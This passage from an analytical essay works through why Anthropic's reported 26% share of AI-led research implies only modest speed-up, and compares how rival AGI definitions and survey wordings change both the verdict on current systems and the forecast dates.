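In September 2026, Anthropic reported that, as of August, its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings, and people still supervised the work. In a system card published the same month, the company reported that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. Cunningham and colleagues, also writing in September, judged the feedback "not currently strong enough".

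These findings are more consistent than they may seem. If machines did 26% of the work instantly and the remaining 74% took as long as before, the whole job would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). To double the pace, machines would have to do half the work instantly. This estimate is rough, because people still spend some time on tasks that Claude "leads", and Claude also helps with tasks that people lead. Clark's figure of almost ten times as much code per researcher is consistent with these findings too. Even if programming itself had become ten times faster, the overall pace would less than double if programming had taken up less than about 55% of the job.

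The same arithmetic makes the missing acceleration weak evidence about later years.

| Share of the work that machines remove | Greatest possible pace |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Automating the first 26% of research work has little visible effect on its pace, while going from 90% to 99% makes it ten times faster. An optimist can therefore argue that the effect will arrive late and suddenly. A critic can reply that the last tenth will contain whatever machines do worst. METR found in its November update that machines were still poor at designing new evaluations, a part of research that takes judgement.

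The share of work that AI does is also different from *r*, because growth would slow even with complete automation if each improvement made the next one hard enough to find. To estimate *r*, somebody would have to compare how much research a company did with how much its systems improved, and allow for the growth in its staff and computers. The faster rise of Anthropic's capability index since October 2025 isn't enough to estimate *r*, because more computing power, more researchers and more help from AI could each have contributed to it.

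A controlled trial inside a company would be more informative. The company could give similar research projects to two groups with the same number of people and the same computing budget, and let only one group use the newest models. If the gap between the groups grew with every generation of models, AI would be adding more and more to research. The company could then compare each gain with the effort spent developing those models to see whether the returns were rising or falling.

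## How rival definitions change the verdict and the date

A company could measure exactly how much AI speeds up its research and still not know whether it had built AGI. People who want the definition settled first have shown that the choice of definition could change the answer. How much it does so in practice depends on which definitions researchers and companies use.

### Success in any environment

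The most general definition is the one that Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, drew from the work of psychologists. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then wrote this as a formula:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), added up over every environment *μ* in the set *E*.

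Here *π* is the agent, which can be anything that chooses its next action from what has happened so far. An environment *μ*, such as a game, returns an observation and a reward after each action. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, which is at most 1. *E* is the set of all such environments that a computer could simulate, including those with an element of chance. *K*(*μ*) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

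Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8 expects 10 next, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits and gives 58.

Specialists score poorly under these weights. Suppose there were only two environments, a coin-guessing game that takes 3 bits to describe and chess, which takes 10 (the real number is much larger). A chess computer that always wins but earns nothing from the coin game scores 2⁻¹⁰ × 1, or about 0.001. A crude learner that earns 0.4 from the coin game and nothing from chess scores 2⁻³ × 0.4 = 0.05, about fifty times as much. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below a very simple program that keeps a record of which actions have paid off.

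Nobody can compute Υ, because no program can calculate *K* for every environment. Suppose a 10,000-bit program could. A few hundred more bits would make it go through all possible descriptions in order and print the first whose *K* is above a million. A program of under 11,000 bits would then print something that, by definition, no program under a million bits can print. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) therefore estimates Υ by running agents on a random sample of programs.

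The choice of weights is also disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The weights depend on the programming language, because the same program can be longer in one language than in another. If one language needs ten more bits than another to describe an environment, that environment's weight falls by a factor of about 1,000. Legg and Hutter expected such differences to be small for any reasonable choice of language.

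Goldfeder and colleagues object that no machine with finite resources could do well in as many environments as Legg and Hutter's formula includes. That is true of the maximum score, which belongs to an ideal agent called AIXI that no computer can run, but the formula can in principle rank agents that fall short of it. The worse problem for forecasters is that nobody knows how people would score. Legg and Hutter suspected that we might not score very high, because much of the brain is specialised for human senses. Without a human score, forecasters can't use the formula to date when machines will match us.

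### Learning from little practice

François Chollet defined intelligence in 2019 as "skill-acquisition efficiency", or how efficiently a system learns new skills. He measures this over a stated range of tasks and accounts for what the system already knew, how much practice it had, and how far the tasks differ from that practice. Goldfeder and colleagues quote the definition with these qualifications.

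Chollet measures intelligence, roughly, by dividing the difficulty of a new task by the sum of the learner's prior knowledge and practice. If a task has a difficulty of 10 units, a learner with 2 units of prior knowledge and 3 of practice scores 10/5 = 2. Another learner with the same prior knowledge and 98 units of practice scores 0.1, even if both end up equally good at the task. On most other definitions the two would be equally intelligent.

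Chollet's full formula also measures information by the length of programs, so nobody can compute it exactly either. His practical substitute is the ARC-AGI puzzles, which use unfamiliar rules to limit the role of practice. But the puzzles can't establish how much a model's training should count. A leading language model has trained on more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes. Its defenders can reply that a person starts with a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution. Whether the model or the person learns more efficiently depends on how much that training and that evolution each count.

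Aguilera Briones adds that the puzzles may measure a talent for that kind of puzzle rather than general intelligence. He accepts that Chollet's supporters can reasonably reply that the puzzles are varied and ordinary people find them easy.

### Most of the work that people pay for

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is much closer to what an employer or a government wants to know, but "most" could refer to hours or to pay. Suppose 60 people do manual work for $20,000 a year each and 40 do desk work for $60,000, all working the same hours. A machine that takes over all the desk work replaces 40% of the hours and 67% of the pay, so it is AGI only if "most" refers to pay.

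Goldfeder and colleagues object that nobody could test a system against an ever-growing set of tasks. The set also changes as machines improve, because work that machines do cheaply stops earning people much money. In 1800 most people worked on farms, and by the standards of that economy today's farm machinery would nearly qualify, except that it needs drivers. Some forecasters avoid this problem by using a fixed list. Aguilera Briones mentions a common threshold, which is that machines could do 90% of the jobs that existed in 2025, whether or not employers use them.

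He also points out that economic value isn't a mental ability. A machine may replace a worker because it is cheap, and it may match people at things nobody pays for. This distinction matters for claims about intelligence, though not for forecasts of unemployment.

### Depth and breadth

In 2023 Google DeepMind proposed several levels of AGI instead of a single threshold. Its framework rates how well a system performs and, separately, how wide a range of tasks it covers.

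| Level | Performance on the tasks covered | Example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | At least that of an unskilled person | ChatGPT, a general system |
| Competent | At least that of the median skilled adult | No general system |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | No general system |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, a narrow system |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | The protein-folding program AlphaFold, a narrow system |

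DeepMind's "Competent AGI" level is closest to what most people had meant by AGI. To reach a given level, a general system has to perform at that level on most of a wide range of mental tasks, including learning new skills. DeepMind grades autonomy on a separate scale, so a system can qualify even if people direct everything it does, though it could not qualify under OpenAI's charter.

Majumdar objects that "human" is not a fixed standard. DeepMind partly answers this objection by defining its percentiles relative to skilled adults, but somebody still has to choose the tasks and measure how well skilled adults do on them.

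DeepMind has begun that work. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), who include Legg, divide general intelligence into ten faculties and propose testing systems against human abilities. Legg has therefore helped to write a standard that relies on comparison with people, nineteen years after the universal measure. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework in March in *Measuring progress toward AGI* and launched a competition to build the tests, so the levels still had no standard test.

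### Ten abilities from human psychology

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues set out a much more detailed test in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They count a machine as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built by finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Each ability is worth up to 10% of the total score.

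| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Both models scored zero for storing memories, which includes recalling the name of someone they met the day before. Companies partly make up for this by giving a model a lot of text to work with at once. Hendrycks and colleagues regard this as a workaround that hides the weakness and fails when a job needs weeks of accumulated experience.

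The standard is higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. A score of 100% means mastery of all ten areas, which is more than having a degree, so many graduates would presumably fall short of it. It is lower in another respect, because the test ignores the body. The psychologist Kevin McGrew's version of the theory has sixteen broad abilities, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) observes that Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six of them, including touch and physical coordination. If those six counted equally and GPT-5 got nothing for them, its total would be 36% instead of 57%. (It would probably get something for specialised knowledge, which is one of the six.)

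Equal weights are a bigger problem for machines than for people. Someone who is good at one of these abilities is usually fairly good at the others, so changing the weights seldom changes a person's result much. GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics and zero for storing memories, so its total depends heavily on the weight given to each.

A zero costs only 10 points in a simple average, however badly it cripples the system. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a machine could reach 90% while having a form of "amnesia", and they recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, instead changes the average. He uses the generalised mean of the ten scores *s*₁ to *s*₁₀,

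*M* = ((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*₁₀^*p*) / 10)^(1/*p*),

where a lower *p* makes it harder for a strong ability to compensate for a weak one. At *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. At *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean. For just two abilities, with scores of 90 and 10, the ordinary average is 50, the geometric mean is 30 and the harmonic mean is 18.

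| | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Average over all *p* from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 16 | 0 | 24 |

(Fourati gives GPT-5 an ordinary average of 58, one point more than Hendrycks and colleagues do.)

The geometric mean of any list that contains a zero is zero. Fourati gets 16 for GPT-5 only because he replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. If he had used 1% instead, the result would be about 39, so this part of his measure depends on a choice unrelated to the machine. He prefers the figure of 24 and supports it by noting that it is close to GPT-5's scores of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2. But models have since passed 90% on those puzzles. By Fourati's method, a system that got zero for storing memories and full marks for everything else would score only about 38. Unless newer models have acquired long-term memory, his measure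 and ARC-AGI-2 no longer agree.

Fourati is right that a single missing ability can make a system useless for many jobs. How much that gap should lower the score depends on the job. An accounting firm could use an assistant with no long-term memory to check tax returns, but not to look after a client for ten years.

### One system, six verdicts

The definitions disagree about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The verdicts below are inferences from published results, and several are uncertain.

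| Definition | Verdict | What decides it | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better than an educated adult at many mental tasks | AGI | Who chooses the tasks | Results on tasks chosen before testing |
| Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence | None | Nobody can compute it | Estimates for Astra and for people on the same environments |
| Chollet's learning efficiency | Undecided | 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness | How much its training counts as practice |
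| OpenAI's charter | Not AGI | Physical work, and weak results on ordinary office work | Success rates across the economy, by hours and by pay |
| DeepMind's levels | At least Emerging AGI | Whether it matches the median skilled adult on most tasks | A comparison with skilled adults on a wide range of tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities | Probably not AGI | Long-term memory | Scores for all ten, and a rule on whether saved notes count as memory |

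Only the definition that lets the claimant choose the tasks gives a clear "yes". GPT-5's scores on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues show how much that choice can change the result. It got 29 of 30 points for general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but 7 of 30 for speed, working memory and memory storage.

Aguilera Briones reached a similar result when he examined the claim that existing systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many mental tasks. Only a definition based on performance could confirm the claim. The systems rated "Emerging" on DeepMind's levels, and neither the ten abilities nor Chollet's approach confirmed that they were AGI. The economic definition could not settle the claim without evidence that machines had replaced labour on a large scale.

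He also rated five definitions as low, partial or high on each of five criteria, such as whether the definition requires breadth and whether it specifies whom the machine has to match. The performance-based definition got the worst ratings, with four lows and a partial. The ratings measure how well a definition would serve as a public standard. He did all the scoring himself and says other people would have to repeat it before the results could be considered validated.

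His evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, and part of it is out of date. The systems did not qualify under Chollet's approach because the best entry in a 2025 competition solved only 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. That reason no longer holds, so the verdict would now depend on harder puzzles and on how much a model's training should count. The objection about long-term memory has held up better. In 2026, Bostrom was still complaining that current systems don't keep learning on the job.

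### Two dates from the same scores

A definition can also seem to change a date without doing so, as the scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 show. The models came out 29 months apart. If the ordinary average keeps rising by 30 points every 29 months, it will reach 100% in early 2029. If Fourati's combined score keeps rising by 17 points over the same interval, it will reach 100% in 2036.

But both forecasts are of the same event, because a system gets 100% on either scale only if it has full marks for all ten abilities. The seven-year gap comes from drawing straight lines on different scales. Extending each ability's trend separately gives no date, because three of the ten, including memory storage, did not improve between the two models.

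The type of average changes the actual date only if the pass mark is below 100%. At 90%, a system with no long-term memory could pass on the ordinary average but fall far short on Fourati's.

### Tasks in 2047, jobs in 2116

The best evidence on how wording affects forecasts comes from a 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. AI Impacts asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both groups were asked when this would be feasible, regardless of whether anyone adopted the machines. The median dates for a 50% chance, which Aguilera Briones cites, were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

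An occupation consists of tasks, including the task of fitting the others together, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. Full automation should therefore be feasible no later than the first event, and the 69-year gap can't mean that it is harder. AI Impacts chose at random who got which question, so a difference between the groups is also unlikely to explain the gap. That leaves the wording and the way the survey led up to each question. Researchers who were asked about full automation had first given dates for particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have reminded them of obstacles that the word "task" doesn't bring to mind.

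The survey also gives some idea of how much the dates depend on opinions about progress. When AI Impacts asked the same questions in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the medians were 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations. A year later they were 13 and 48 years earlier, although the 2023 survey also covered a wider group of researchers. Even with the wording fixed, the researchers were very unsure about the date. Their combined 2023 forecast for tasks gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

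### Comparing the forecasts of 2026

Besides its question on the first general AI system, Metaculus has one on "weakly general" AI. The weaker standard requires a single system to pass a less demanding Turing test, answer questions that need common sense, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game from limited play. The stronger standard replaces these with harder tests, including the two-hour Turing test and assembling a model car with robotic hands. In July 2026, Metaculus listed forecasts of August 2028 for the weaker standard, from about 1,800 people, and October 2032 for the stronger one, from about 1,900.

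The difference is just over four years. Unlike the gap in the AI Impacts survey, it makes sense, because the second test is harder and no system can pass it until robots improve. But forecasters were not randomly assigned to the questions, and the two groups only partly overlap. The gap is also much smaller than the uncertainty on the stronger question, where the middle half of the probability spanned eleven and a half years in February 2025.

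The Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters about a form of AGI that does better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. This is stricter than DeepMind's "Expert" level, which covers most tasks rather than every occupation. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median forecast of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records.

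Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the experts gave a median chance of 80%. Half of 80% is 40%, so their forecast implies roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and a later date for even odds. This calculation is rough because the medians may come from different people. Comparing 2050 directly with the Metaculus dates makes the experts look more optimistic than they are.

| Comparison | What differs | Gap between medians |
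|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts 2023, every task and every occupation | Wording and the questions leading up to it | 69 years |
| AI Impacts 2022 and 2023, every task | Year, and partly the sample | 13 years |
| Metaculus 2026, weaker and stronger test | Test, and partly the forecasters | 4 years |
| Forecasting Research Institute 2026, experts and superforecasters | Forecasters | 3 years |
| Metaculus's stronger test and the institute's experts | Test, forecasters and the assumption about 2100 | 18 years |

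The three-year gap between experts and superforecasters is a gap between medians, which don't show how much people within each group disagree. Other groups have differed more when asked the same question. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, participants in the AGI conferences gave 2040 and the most cited AI authors gave 2050.

We can't tell how much of the 18-year gap in the last row comes from the definitions and how much from beliefs about progress. Each test requires something the other doesn't. Metaculus requires robotic hands, while the institute requires a machine to beat most professionals at every desk job. The institute could find out how much the definitions matter by asking its experts the Metaculus question too. If they said 2032, the gap would come from the definitions, and if they still said 2050, it would come from their view of progress.
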